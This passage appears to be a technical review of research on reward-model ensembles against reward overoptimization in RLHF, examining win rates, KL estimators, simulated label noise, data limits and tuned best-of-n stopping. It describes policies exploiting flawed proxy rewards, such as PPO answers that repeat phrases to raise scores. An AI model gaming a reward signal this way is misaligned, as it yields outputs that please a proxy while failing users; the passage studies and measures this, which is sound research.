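Measurements of disagreement support the proposed mechanism. With noisy labels, the variance among the members' scores grew about 2.5 times while PPO optimized their mean. With the uncertainty-weighted rule and λ = 0.1, it grew by about 20%. That rule penalizes variance directly, so it should produce a smaller increase if the optimizer works at all. The result for the mean is more informative because it shows that optimization without that penalty drives the policy toward answers on which the members disagree.

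Sample answers show that the conservative rules can reduce repetition without fixing factual errors. Given a prompt about the closest airport to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model names Seattle–Tacoma and then repeats many times that it is a major hub. The two policies trained with the conservative rules are much less repetitive, but one places the airport 43 miles away and the other 70 miles east of the city. It is about 14 miles south of downtown, so the single-model policy's answer of 10 miles is the closest of the three. Reward models with 44 million parameters probably don't encode the distance, so all five can fail to penalize the same error.

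### From the end of the run to the peak

The 30% and 75% gains compare scores at n = 12,500, where the single models may already have passed their peak. The paper prints its curves as plots and gives no number for the peak, but converting a final gain into a gain over the peak is simple. Suppose the ensemble's final score is higher than the single model's by a fraction g, and the single model has lost a fraction s of its peak score. The ensemble's gain over that peak is then

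(1 + g)(1 − s) − 1

With g = 0.75 and s = 0.20, this is 1.75 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.40, or 40%. The conservative rules did not overoptimize under best-of-n, so their final scores are close to their peaks, and the 40% compares one peak with the other.

| Single model's fall from its peak | Gain over the peak if the final gain is 30% | Gain over the peak if the final gain is 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 75% |
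| 10% | 17% | 58% |
| 20% | 4% | 40% |
| 30% | −9% | 23% |
| 40% | −22% | 5% |

If the average single model had lost 43% of its peak score, the 75% gain would disappear when measured against that peak. The 30% gain would disappear if the loss were 23%.

With clean labels, the fall from the peak was probably small. Coste and colleagues write in a note on their reproduction of the 2022 results that they used noisy labels because overoptimization was hard to observe within their range of n. Most of the 30% gain would therefore probably remain if the methods were compared at their peaks. But taking the mean of the five scores, which does not penalize disagreement, produced a similar gain. The gain seems to come more from averaging imperfect scores, which gives a more accurate ranking, than from preventing a collapse.

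With noisy labels, the single models visibly overoptimized, so the gain over their peak score must be smaller than 75%. It could still be substantial. If a single model lost a quarter of its peak score, the gain over that peak would be 31%.

Averaging the five single-model curves also makes their peak look lower. Suppose one reward model scores 1.0 at n = 100 and 0.6 at n = 1,000, while another scores 0.7 and then 1.0. Their average peaks at 0.85 and falls to 0.80, but stopping each at its own best point would give an average of 1.0. A comparison with early stopping should therefore use the average of the individual peaks.

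Anyone can now make that comparison with fairly little compute, because the step that needed the most, generating and scoring the answers, is done and the answers are public with their gold scores. They would still need to train five small reward models and run the code in *llm optimization*, which calculates proxy and gold scores at 16 values of n, from 1 to 12,500, for each single model and each ensemble.

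The length of the run also seems to matter for PPO. Coste and colleagues trained policies against the 1.3-billion-parameter proxies for 6,000 steps instead of 3,000 because optimization was slower. They report that the ensembles' advantage over single models became clearer with the longer training.

### How a 75% gain can be a 58% win rate

Coste and colleagues also counted how often an ensemble's answer had a higher gold score than a single model's answer to the same prompt. These win rates are from the end of optimization, averaged over the five single models, and come from the paper's conference version.

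| Optimizer | Proxy size | Wrong labels | Mean | Worst-case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 44M | none | 54.9% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| Best-of-n | 44M | 25% | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 7M | 25% | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3B | 25% | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 44M | none | 58.1% | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| PPO | 44M | 25% | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
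| PPO | 7M | 25% | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3B | 25% | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

The 75% gain in average gold score corresponds to a win rate of about 58%, where 50% would mean no advantage. The single model still gives the better answer to roughly two prompts in five.

The two numbers are compatible because a win rate ignores the size of each win. For example, on 100 prompts the single model might average 0.80 and the ensemble 1.40, a gain of 75%. The methods could be evenly matched on 84 of those prompts, each winning 42 by small margins. On the other 16, the single model might give a terrible answer and lose by 3.75 points. The ensemble would then win 58 prompts, and its average advantage of 16 × 3.75 / 100 = 0.60 would come from avoiding those terrible answers.

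A small improvement across all prompts could produce the same figures. If the differences between the two methods follow a bell curve, a 58% win rate means that the average difference is about a fifth of the standard deviation of those differences. If that standard deviation is 3 points, the average difference is again 0.60 points. The gain looks large as a percentage because the single model's average of 0.80 is small compared with the variation between prompts.

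The published averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is closer to the truth, though the repetitive PPO answers suggest that disasters do occur. A histogram of the differences in gold score would show which one is. The distinction matters in practice because a developer might be able to catch rare disasters with a simple filter for repetition or extreme length.

When the labels change from clean to noisy, the percentage gain rises from about 30% to 75%, but the conservative rules' win rates rise by only about one point. Noise seems mostly to have made the single models' bad answers worse, or to have lowered the average score used as the percentage's denominator.

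The percentage also depends on where the gold score's zero is set. Gao and colleagues set it at the starting policy's average score, but Coste and colleagues do not describe doing so. With final scores of 0.80 and 1.40, the 75% gain would become 150% if the zero were moved to a starting average of 0.40, and 50% if it were moved to a starting average of −0.40. Win rates avoid this problem, because moving the zero does not change which of two answers scores higher.

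The best-of-n win rates may slightly understate the difference between the methods. All methods pick from the same pool, so two of them will sometimes rank the same answer first. The winner on that prompt then depends on the remaining 1% of the weight, which gives each method a roughly even chance. If this happened on a quarter of the prompts, an overall win rate of 58% would mean a win rate of 61% on the other prompts.

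With 1,000 prompts, a win rate near 58% has a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the ensembles' advantage is too large to be chance. For the 44-million-parameter proxies under best-of-n with noisy labels, the mean reaches 57.8% and the conservative rules for combining scores reach about 58.3%, a difference smaller than the sampling error. Averaging therefore accounts for nearly all of the advantage, even though the mean overoptimized and the conservative rules did not. If the mean's average gold score also ended close to theirs, its peak was probably at least as high.

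Penalizing disagreement among the reward models matters more under PPO, especially with the smallest proxies. In that setting, averaging their scores wins 50.8% of comparisons, while the worst-case rule wins 57.9% and the uncertainty-weighted rule 59.0%. PPO keeps changing the policy in whatever direction raises the score, so it can exploit one faulty model's errors further than selecting from a fixed pool of answers can.

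The highest win rates, 71% to 74%, came from the 1.3-billion-parameter proxies under best-of-n. The headline percentages cover only the 44-million-parameter proxies. The larger proxies' win rates are good evidence that ensembles help larger reward models too, but running five models of that size takes far more compute than running one, so it's unclear whether the ensemble would still win at equal compute.

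### The average single model and the best one

The baseline in all of these results is the average performance of five reward models used individually. That is the right comparison for a developer who would otherwise train only one model, since nobody knows in advance how good that model will be. But a developer who has trained five could also keep only the best one, and scoring would then take a fifth of the compute that the ensemble needs.

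The individual curves show that the choice of single reward model can matter. With clean labels, several of the five models overoptimized under best-of-n, but at least one did not. That model had the highest validation loss of the five, so selecting the model with the lowest loss would have excluded it.

This is somewhat surprising, because Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data. Both findings can be right if loss predicts robustness across models of very different quality but is a poor guide to the small differences between seeds. Choosing the best of five would then require true scores for the answers that each model selects after optimization.

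The ensemble probably beat even the best single model at the end of the best-of-n run. Coste and colleagues report each win rate as an average over the five single models, with a standard deviation. None of five numbers can be more than two standard deviations below their average. The uncertainty-weighted rule with noisy labels has an average win rate of 58.2% and a standard deviation of 1.0 point, so it must have won at least about 56% of the time against each single model. The same calculation gives at least about 55% for either conservative rule with the 44-million-parameter proxies, with or without label noise.

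For PPO, the standard deviations are about three points, and the corresponding minimum is roughly 53%. This minimum is less exact because the reported values also average over three training runs.

Given these bounds, a few bad seeds can't account for the whole advantage, but the bounds apply only to the final policies. A single model that wins 44% of comparisons at n = 12,500 might have won more than half if its developer had stopped at n = 1,000. A win rate above 50% also doesn't guarantee a higher average gold score.

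### What the KL sweep covers

For their main PPO results, Coste and colleagues tried several KL penalties and used the one that gave each method its best final gold score. This was 0.01 for the single models and both conservative rules, with either clean or noisy labels. For the mean, it was 0.01 with clean labels and 0.1 with noisy labels.

The conservative rules had win rates of 62% and 63% against single models that used the best penalty in the sweep. This avoids a common weakness in such comparisons, where the new method gets a tuned penalty and the baseline gets a default. With noisy labels, the conservative rules also matched or beat the single models' average final score at every penalty tested. The advantage was clearest at small penalties. A large penalty keeps any policy close to its starting point, where it has few opportunities to exploit a reward model.

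The single model achieved its best final gold score with a penalty of 0.01, although some overoptimization remained. It needed a penalty of 0.2 to avoid any decline in gold score. If the policy's average log ratio is 10 nats, a penalty of 0.01 subtracts 0.1 from the average reward and a penalty of 0.2 subtracts 2. The larger penalty prevented the decline partly by keeping the score from rising.

The sweep leaves out a stronger baseline, which is to stop early at a penalty of 0.01. At that penalty, the single model's gold score peaked and then declined, but its final score was still at least as good as the final score at every other penalty tested. Stopping at the peak would therefore have beaten every penalty in the sweep at 3,000 steps. The main comparison uses the best penalty for a fixed run length, but not the best combination of penalty and run length.

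Eisenstein and colleagues' objection to measuring policies in the middle of training applies here too, because some policies may still have been changing quickly at 3,000 steps while others had nearly stopped changing.

Choosing a penalty this way also requires gold scores or a trusted substitute. Anyone who can get these scores for several penalties can probably also get them at several points during training, and could use them to stop training against a single reward model when the score is near its peak.

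### Half the squared log ratio

The horizontal axis of the PPO plots shows a KL divergence estimated from sampled answers. For one answer, let L be the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average of L over the trained policy's answers. Estimating it by averaging L over a sample is correct in the long run, but in small samples the estimate is noisy and can be negative, which a true KL divergence never is. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* identifies the same two faults and proposes an estimator that replaces part of the random sampling with an exact average.

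Coste and colleagues instead averaged L²/2, which is never negative. They took this estimator from Schulman's 2020 blog post *Approximating KL Divergence*, which recommends it for its low noise and shows that it is nearly correct when the two distributions are close. It becomes badly wrong when they are far apart. If every answer has L = 10, the true KL divergence is 10 nats, but the estimate is 10²/2 = 50 nats.

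Schulman tested it on two bell curves with the same width and different centers. There, L has an average of K, the true divergence, and a variance of 2K. The average of L² is therefore K² + 2K, and half of that is K + K²/2, so the estimator's error of K²/2 grows with the square of the divergence.

| True KL (nats) | Average reported value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 25% |
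| 2 | 4 | 100% |
| 10 | 60 | 500% |
| 16.3 | 149 | 814% |

In simulations, Schulman measured errors of 0.2% and 25% for the first two rows. The remaining rows follow from the formula.

How much this affects the PPO plots depends on whether the researchers squared the log ratio of each whole answer, or squared the log ratio of each token and added up the results. Neither the paper's formula nor the documentation of its code specifies which. In an answer of 200 tokens, for example, half the tokens might have a log ratio of 0.35 and the other half −0.25. The log ratio of the whole answer is then L = 35 − 25 = 10, and squaring it as a whole gives 10²/2 = 50. Squaring token by token gives 100 × 0.35²/2 + 100 × 0.25²/2 = 9.25, which is close to the correct value because the policy has changed only a little at each token.

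If Coste and colleagues used whole answers, the PPO policies moved much less than the plotted values indicate. The average of L² can't be smaller than the square of the average of L, so the true divergence is at most the square root of twice the reported value. At 150, where they cut off their plots, the true value is at most √300, or about 17.3 nats.

The same estimator would also have given a much higher value for best-of-n. At n = 12,500, the usual formula gives 8.4 nats. If no answer appears twice in the sample, L has an average of 8.4 and a variance of about 1, so half the average square is (8.4² + 1)/2, or about 36. Part of the apparent difference between 8.4 nats for best-of-n and 150 for PPO may therefore come from the different methods of calculation. Coste and colleagues warn that the two scales differ, partly because of how they calculated the KL divergence.

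The whole-answer version can even distort a comparison between two PPO policies. Suppose L is 10 for every answer from one policy, while for another it is 0 for half the answers and 20 for the rest. Both have a true divergence of 10 nats, but the estimator gives 50 for the first and 100 for the second. A policy that has changed some of its answers drastically would therefore appear farther right on the KL axis than one that has changed all of them moderately. If single models tend to produce more extreme changes than ensembles, the plots would place the single models' gold scores too far right relative to the ensembles' scores.

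This weakens any claim that the ensemble has a higher gold–KL frontier under PPO. It doesn't affect the final gold scores or the win rates, which don't use KL divergence, and it shouldn't affect the penalty, because the paper's formula for that uses the ordinary log ratio.

Schulman's post also gives a better estimator, (r − 1) − log r, where r is the answer's starting probability divided by its new one. It is never negative, and its average is correct. For an answer with L = 10, it gives about 9. The difference from 10 comes from answers that the new policy almost never writes, which a small sample will usually miss. Rerunning the evaluation with this formula, and stating whether it applies to tokens or whole answers, would remove most of the ambiguity.

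### When nobody can see the peak

A developer who sees only proxy scores cannot tell when the gold score peaks, and so cannot know when to stop optimizing against a single reward model. Coste and colleagues are therefore right that a method whose gold score stays flat is valuable, even if a perfectly timed stop with a single model would have done as well.

Coste and colleagues' best evidence is the 10,000-step run, which lasted more than three times as long as their standard runs. The ensembles' scores stayed near their peak, so a team that trained too long by mistake would have lost little quality.

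Still, a longer run does not necessarily optimize the policy much further. Gao and colleagues saw that a KL penalty can make the policy's distance from its starting point level off as training continues. Coste and colleagues also list a cosine learning rate schedule, with an initial rate of 10⁻⁶ and a second setting of 10⁻⁷. If the rate declined toward that lower value during the run, later steps changed the policy less than early ones. The ensembles still explain part of the result, because at the same penalty a single model's score had already declined within 3,000 steps.

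The paper's claim that performance stays close to optimal "no matter how far the model is optimized" goes beyond this evidence. The long run covers one proxy size, one noise level and one penalty. Without a penalty, policies overoptimized within 3,000 steps even under the conservative rules. And a score that stays near its own maximum is not necessarily near the best score a policy of this size could reach.

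The results across penalties are better evidence for using an ensemble when gold scores are unavailable. In the noisy-label experiments, a developer could have picked any tested penalty without knowing which was best, trained for 3,000 steps, and done at least as well on average with either conservative rule as with a single reward model. Both rules did much better than the single model at small penalties, which allow the most improvement but also the most overoptimization.

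## Random label errors and the amount of preference data

Coste and colleagues measured their largest gain from ensembles after mislabeling 25% of the preference pairs to imitate human disagreement. But the wrong labels caused much of the overoptimization that the ensembles reduced, since it was hard to observe under best-of-n without those labels. Whether the gain carries over to real data depends on whether people make the same kind of errors, and on how much optimization a reward model trained on 46,000 comparisons can support.

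### Where the 25% comes from

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, used the same error rate in a simulator that has 13 combinations of language model and prompt in place of human annotators. They replaced half of the simulated labels with coin tosses, which made 25% of the labels wrong because a toss matches the original label half the time.

They tested flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced overoptimization. With 25% of labels flipped, the best value of n was about 16. Without flips, the win rate kept rising with n, whether the labels came from all 13 simulated annotators or from a single GPT-4 prompt. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites this as evidence that best-of-n gets worse beyond 16 samples, and describes 25% as the amount of disagreement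 in real preference data.

Dubois and colleagues had a good reason to choose the noise rate that produces the effect, although doing so may sound circular. When they trained reward models on real human labels, quality also rose and then fell, under both PPO and best-of-n. A simulator without the added noise would not have reproduced this.

A 25% disagreement rate corresponds to an error rate of only about 15%, assuming that every pair has a right answer and that two annotators make errors independently at the same rate. If each annotator got 25% of pairs wrong, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs, and would disagree on the other 37.5%.

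Even so, 25% is close to the error rate of the crowdworkers in AlpacaFarm. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one label differed from the majority of three others. If each label is wrong with probability ε, the majority is wrong with probability 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³, or 15.6% at ε = 0.25. A single label then differs from the majority 0.25 × 0.844 + 0.75 × 0.156 = 33% of the time. The error rates in the last column below come from solving for ε given the measured disagreement.

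| Source of labels | Differs from the majority of three | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 10% | 8% |
| 13 simulated annotators, no flips | 26% | 20% |
| Human crowdworkers | 35% | 27% |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% flips | 43% | 35% |

By this measure, Coste and colleagues' labels, with an error rate of exactly 25%, are about as noisy as human labels. AlpacaFarm's labels are noisier because its simulated annotators already disagreed before the coin tosses. The estimates assume that errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, which is probably not true of human errors.

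Wrong labels do real damage, so experiments should also compare ensembles with cleaner labels. In human comparisons with an OpenAI reference model, a PPO policy trained on AlpacaFarm's noisy simulated labels won 43% of the time, no better than the starting policy's 44%. A policy trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and one trained on human labels won 55%. Taking the majority of three votes per pair would also help, cutting an error rate of 25% to 15.6% if the errors are independent. AlpacaFarm's human labels cost about $3,000 for 10,000 pairs, so two more votes on each would cost about $6,000.

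### What random flips do to the training signal

Let p be the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B. After an experimenter flips a share ε of the labels at random, A can win in two ways. Either the annotator preferred A and the label stayed, with probability (1 − ε)p, or the annotator preferred B and the label flipped, with probability ε(1 − p). The sum is

(1 − 2ε)p + ε

At ε = 0.25, a preference probability of 1 becomes 0.75. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference probability p corresponds to a score gap equal to its logit, log[p / (1 − p)].

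| Original probability | Matching score gap | Probability after 25% flips | Matching score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.745 | 1.07 |
| 1.00 | no limit | 0.75 | 1.10 |

Small gaps shrink by half, and no pair's label probabilities imply a gap above 1.10. But the ranking stays the same, because a stronger original preference still gives a higher probability for any ε below 0.5. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so with unlimited data it would choose much the same answers as before.

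PPO uses the scores themselves, so a given KL penalty restrains the policy more when the gaps between scores are smaller. If every gap halves, a penalty of 0.01 restrains the policy as much as 0.02 did before. The same penalty can therefore have different effects in the clean and noisy experiments. Dubois and colleagues used a penalty of 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones, and they note that suitable values depend on the scale of the reward.

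Random flips greatly reduce the information in a finite dataset. A correct yes-or-no label carries up to one bit. When a share ε of the labels is wrong, the limit falls to 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) bits per label, which is 0.19 at ε = 0.25. At that rate, the 46,000 noisy comparisons in the ensemble experiments contain at most as much information as about 8,700 clean ones.

Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal this loss. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models' accuracy hardly changed until 30–40% of the labels were wrong, although their predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5, as the formula implies. This is compatible with AlpacaFarm's overoptimization with 25% of labels wrong, because accuracy is averaged over ordinary pairs, while best-of-n returns only the highest-scoring answer. When n is large, a few large errors can ruin the result.

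When ε is known, a small change to the training loss can correct for random flips:

−log[(1 − 2ε) σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + ε]

Suppose a label is wrong and the reward model rightly scores the "chosen" answer 5 points below the rejected one. The ordinary loss is 5.01, and it pulls the gap toward the wrong label with a slope of 0.99. With ε = 0.25, the corrected loss is 1.37 and the slope is only 0.01, so the wrong label has almost no effect. In a simulation the experimenter knows ε exactly, so a single reward model trained with the corrected loss is a natural baseline that takes little compute. Coste and colleagues trained their reward models with the ordinary loss.

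Real annotators don't have a known, uniform error rate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method for such data that can ignore a preset share of the examples, those whose labels conflict with the labels of similar answers. In a synthetic demonstration, the method excluded all the wrong labels when it used only 60% of the data. It might also discard unusual but genuine preferences.

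### Why reward models trained on the same errors disagree

In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the five ensemble members are trained on the same wrong labels and differ only in their random seeds, so one might expect them to make the same mistakes.

Training for five epochs, or passes through the data, probably enlarges these small differences, because repeated passes encourage a reward model to memorize individual labels. To fit a label that wrongly favors a poor answer, the model must learn to score some feature of that answer more highly, such as a phrase or its formatting. Many features would work, and the starting values and data order can influence which one the model learns. The members then make different mistakes on new answers.

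Averaging reduces only the part of the error that differs between members. If the errors have a shared part with variance s² and an individual part with variance v², the mean of k members has an error variance of

s² + v²/k

With s² = v² = 0.5, a single reward model has an error variance of 1.0, an ensemble of five has 0.6, and an ensemble of a hundred has 0.505. Adding members helps less and less because the shared part of the variance stays at 0.5.

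The measured disagreement supports this account. With clean labels, the variance among the members' scores started small and almost tripled while PPO optimized the mean score, but it grew relatively little under the uncertainty-weighted rule. With 25% of labels wrong, the variance started much higher. This higher starting point is the most informative result, because random flips should, if anything, shrink score differences. The members seem to have learned different errors from the same wrong labels. The variance doesn't show how much error the members shared, since a mistake common to all five adds nothing to it.

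The ensembles kept their advantage when Coste and colleagues raised the share of wrong labels to 35%, both under best-of-n and under PPO with a KL penalty of 0.01. The benefit is not specific to a 25% error rate. At 35%, the labels support a score gap of only 0.62 even when one response is certain to be preferred, and 46,000 labels contain no more information than about 3,000 clean ones. But the experiment only increases the same kind of noise, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of error.

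Ensembles also don't fully make up for the gold score lost to label noise. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, 15% label noise lowered the gold score of every method tested, including a worst-case ensemble.

### Close calls and systematic bias

Uniform flips are an odd model of human error. An annotator who compares a good answer with pages of repetition is very unlikely to choose the repetition, yet uniform flips reverse that label as often as any other. A more natural design draws each label from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. If the gold scores differ by Δ, the label is wrong with probability σ(−Δ):

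| Gold score difference | Probability of a wrong label |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.7% |

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests both random label errors and errors that depend on the example, and calls the second kind more realistic because annotators disagree more on ambiguous pairs. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) also analyzes the two separately, and notes that with the second kind, the correct labels are concentrated on clear-cut cases.

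Bradley–Terry errors mostly affect nearly tied pairs, so learning the wrong order does little harm. They also match the training loss exactly, so with enough data a reward model can recover the gold score gaps at full size. Uniform flips label terrible answers as better than good ones a quarter of the time. Best-of-n with thousands of samples is likely to find the resulting mistakes, and if those mistakes differ between members, an ensemble is well suited to removing them. Ensemble gains measured with uniform flips may therefore overstate the benefit on human data, even when the overall error rate is realistic.

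Recent measurements suggest that people are less reliable on close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 participants rejudged 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If the errors in the two sessions were independent, these figures imply error rates of about 20% overall, 15% for clear preferences and 29% for slight ones. With so few comparisons, the difference between the last two rates could be due to chance. But even 15% is far more than a Bradley–Terry model would predict for very large gaps, so human error may lie between the two designs.

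Estimated error rates for whole datasets vary widely. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, which flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions, on five public preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. The highest figures need caution because the error may be in the model's prediction and not in the label. Even so, the range shows that no single flip rate can represent human preference data.

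Some human errors are also systematic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent annotators from their analysis of harm ratings in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. The majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistent annotators' errors had balanced out, removing those annotators would have barely changed the means. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether working conditions also shift a rater's judgments systematically, and whether reward models then learn the shift.

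Averaging reward models cannot remove a systematic bias in the labels. Suppose annotators choose according to quality plus a small bonus for length. With more data, every reward model comes closer to scoring quality plus the same bonus, so the ensemble members agree more closely but the error remains. If the label errors are random flips instead, more data reduces both the disagreement and the error.

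Length is a plausible example. The annotators in AlpacaFarm preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the answer with a list 69% of the time. Best-of-128 sampling with a reward model trained on human labels raised the average answer length from 278 characters to 680. Some of the extra length was probably useful, but we can't tell from these figures how much came from the bias. Coste and colleagues' gold model was also trained on AlpacaFarm's human labels. If it has the same preference for length, their experiment counts needlessly long answers as better.

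### How much optimization the data can support

The amount of preference data also limits how far optimization can usefully go. Aouad and colleagues derived such a limit and tested it with single reward models in September 2026.

In their theory, each possible answer has a gold score drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The policy has no information about the rest, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, it can pick the highest-scoring of the 2pM answers it knows something about. The expected maximum of m draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m), so the gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. Combined with the limit of σ√(2K) for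 a KL budget of K nats, the result is

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), a larger KL budget doesn't raise the bound, and further optimization against a flawed proxy may make the answers worse. Ignoring constants, the gain grows as √min(log M, K).

Aouad and colleagues used their 70-billion-parameter gold model to label 300,000 pairs of answers, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, in a single pass through the data. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded each proxy's highest average gold gain at any n, which gives every proxy an oracle stopping rule.

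The peak gain closely followed a + b√log M, where a and b are fitted constants. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with clean labels, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a curve based on log M, 80.3% for one based on √M, and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The experiment clearly rules out the last two. It separates √log M from log M less decisively, because √log M only rises from 2.5 to 3.6 over the whole range of data, so the two curves look almost alike. The results for the larger proxies with clean labels favored √log M more clearly.

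The label-noise experiment drew labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them. The same curve explained 95–96% of the variation, compared with 97–99% for clean labels, though log M fit very slightly better for the smallest proxy. The theory predicts the same growth with Bradley–Terry errors, but only once there are enough comparisons for the noise to average out. The prediction doesn't cover uniform flips or a systematic bias.

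The results also held when best-of-n was replaced with an idealized KL-penalized policy, calculated by reweighting the sampled answers. The experiments did not include PPO training or human labels, both of which the paper lists as future work. In the four prompts examined, the gold scores were not quite normally distributed, with longer tails toward low scores than toward high ones.

Aouad and colleagues recommend scaling the KL budget with log(pM). The formula alone isn't enough to set the budget, because p is an idealized measure of how well comparisons carry over to new prompts, and nobody knows its value for a real dataset. Even if p were known, the range of possible budgets would be wide. With p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, the upper limit is log 6,001 = 8.7 nats, which corresponds to best-of-n with about 16,000 answers. The gain they prove achievable depends on log(p√(2M)), which is 2.0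 nats, or about 20 answers.

The rule is more useful for adjusting a KL budget a team has already measured. Under best-of-n, KL is roughly log n − 1, so adding log 4 nats to the budget means sampling four times as many answers. If a team finds the best n for a reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons, the best n for one trained on 40,000 should be two to four times as large, depending on whether the achievable gain or the upper limit is the better guide.

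By this rule, the best n would rise from 16 with AlpacaFarm's 10,000 comparisons to between 34 and 74 with 46,000. This is only a rough estimate, because the experiments differ in their models and labels. But Coste and colleagues measured their main gains at n = 12,500, more than 150 times higher, and used the same n for every dataset size they tried. If the best n for the single reward models was at most a few hundred, much of the ensembles' advantage at 12,500 came from degrading less when n was too high. This is another reason to compare each method at its own best n, found separately for each amount of data.

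In this theory, the upper limit applies to any policy that learns only from the M comparisons, so an ensemble trained on the same data is subject to it too. An ensemble can still use those comparisons better by averaging out some of the noise, and the peak gain grows so slowly with M that even a small improvement could save a lot of labeling. If the peak gain is proportional to √log M, raising it by 5% through data alone would take about 138,000 comparisons instead of 46,000. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the real figure would differ.

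## One reward model with a tuned stopping rule, 2025–2026

Khalaf and colleagues rebuilt the setup that Coste and colleagues had used for their ensembles and tested one reward model with a carefully chosen strength of selection. They found that a good choice largely prevents the decline in gold score. They did not run an ensemble, so their results don't show how much of its advantage would remain over a single model tuned this way.

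### Two softer versions of best-of-n

Soft best-of-n generates n answers as usual but does not always return the top one. It picks answer i at random with probability

P(i) = exp(λ × score_i) / (sum of exp(λ × score_j) over all n answers)

This λ is unrelated to the one in uncertainty-weighted scoring. At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the method turns into ordinary best-of-n.

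Suppose the policy writes three answers, A, B and C, with proxy scores of 1, 2 and 3 and gold scores of 0, 1 and 0.4. The proxy overrates C, ranking it above B even though C's gold score is lower.

| λ | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Expected gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.47 |
| 1 | 9% | 24% | 67% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 2% | 12% | 87% | 0.46 |
| Very large | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

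At λ = 1 the three weights are e¹ = 2.72, e² = 7.39 and e³ = 20.09, so C's chance is 20.09/30.19, or 67%. In this example, relying on the proxy helps up to a point, but relying on it completely hurts.

Best-of-Poisson generates a random number of answers and always returns the highest-scoring one. The number of answers is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. With μ = 2, it generates three answers on average, but 14% of the time it generates only one and returns it whatever its score.

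Khalaf and colleagues convert proxy scores to percentiles and show that best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is then within 0.007 nats of the minimum possible at the same average score. Best-of-Poisson therefore behaves almost exactly like an ideal KL-penalized policy, so a developer can try many penalty strengths without training a new policy for each.

### What the tuning needs to know

To choose n, λ or μ, Khalaf and colleagues wrote HedgeTune, the algorithm behind their one-time calibration against gold scores. It first converts the proxy scores to percentiles u between 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns an answer at percentile u with probability density n × u^(n−1), so the expected gold score at any n is

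∫ gold(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

HedgeTune looks for the n at which this quantity stops rising. It does the same for λ and μ with their own densities.

In a toy example from the paper, the gold score is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1. It rises until the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the top. The expected gold score under best-of-n is 0.19 at n = 1, peaks at 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, and falls to 0.32 by n = 80.

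The calibration depends on gold scores for rare answers. At n = 1,000, half of the returned answers come from the top 0.07% of proxy scores. A random sample of 10,000 answers would contain only about seven from that range, so a team paying for human ratings should collect most of them on the answers with the highest proxy scores.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, for any bounded gold score, the expected gold score has at most one turning point as n grows. This claim is too strong. Suppose the gold score is 1 below the 60th percentile, 0 from there to the 99th, 1 from the 99th to the 99.9th, and 0 above that. The expected gold score is then 0.61 at n = 1, 0.09 at n = 8, 0.69 at n = 300 and 0.01 at n = 5,000, so it has two turning points. The conclusion holds when the gold score rises and then falls only once as the percentile increases. Otherwise, a developer who raises n and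 stops at the first decline could miss a better result at a larger n.

### How much of the ensemble's gain tuning recovers

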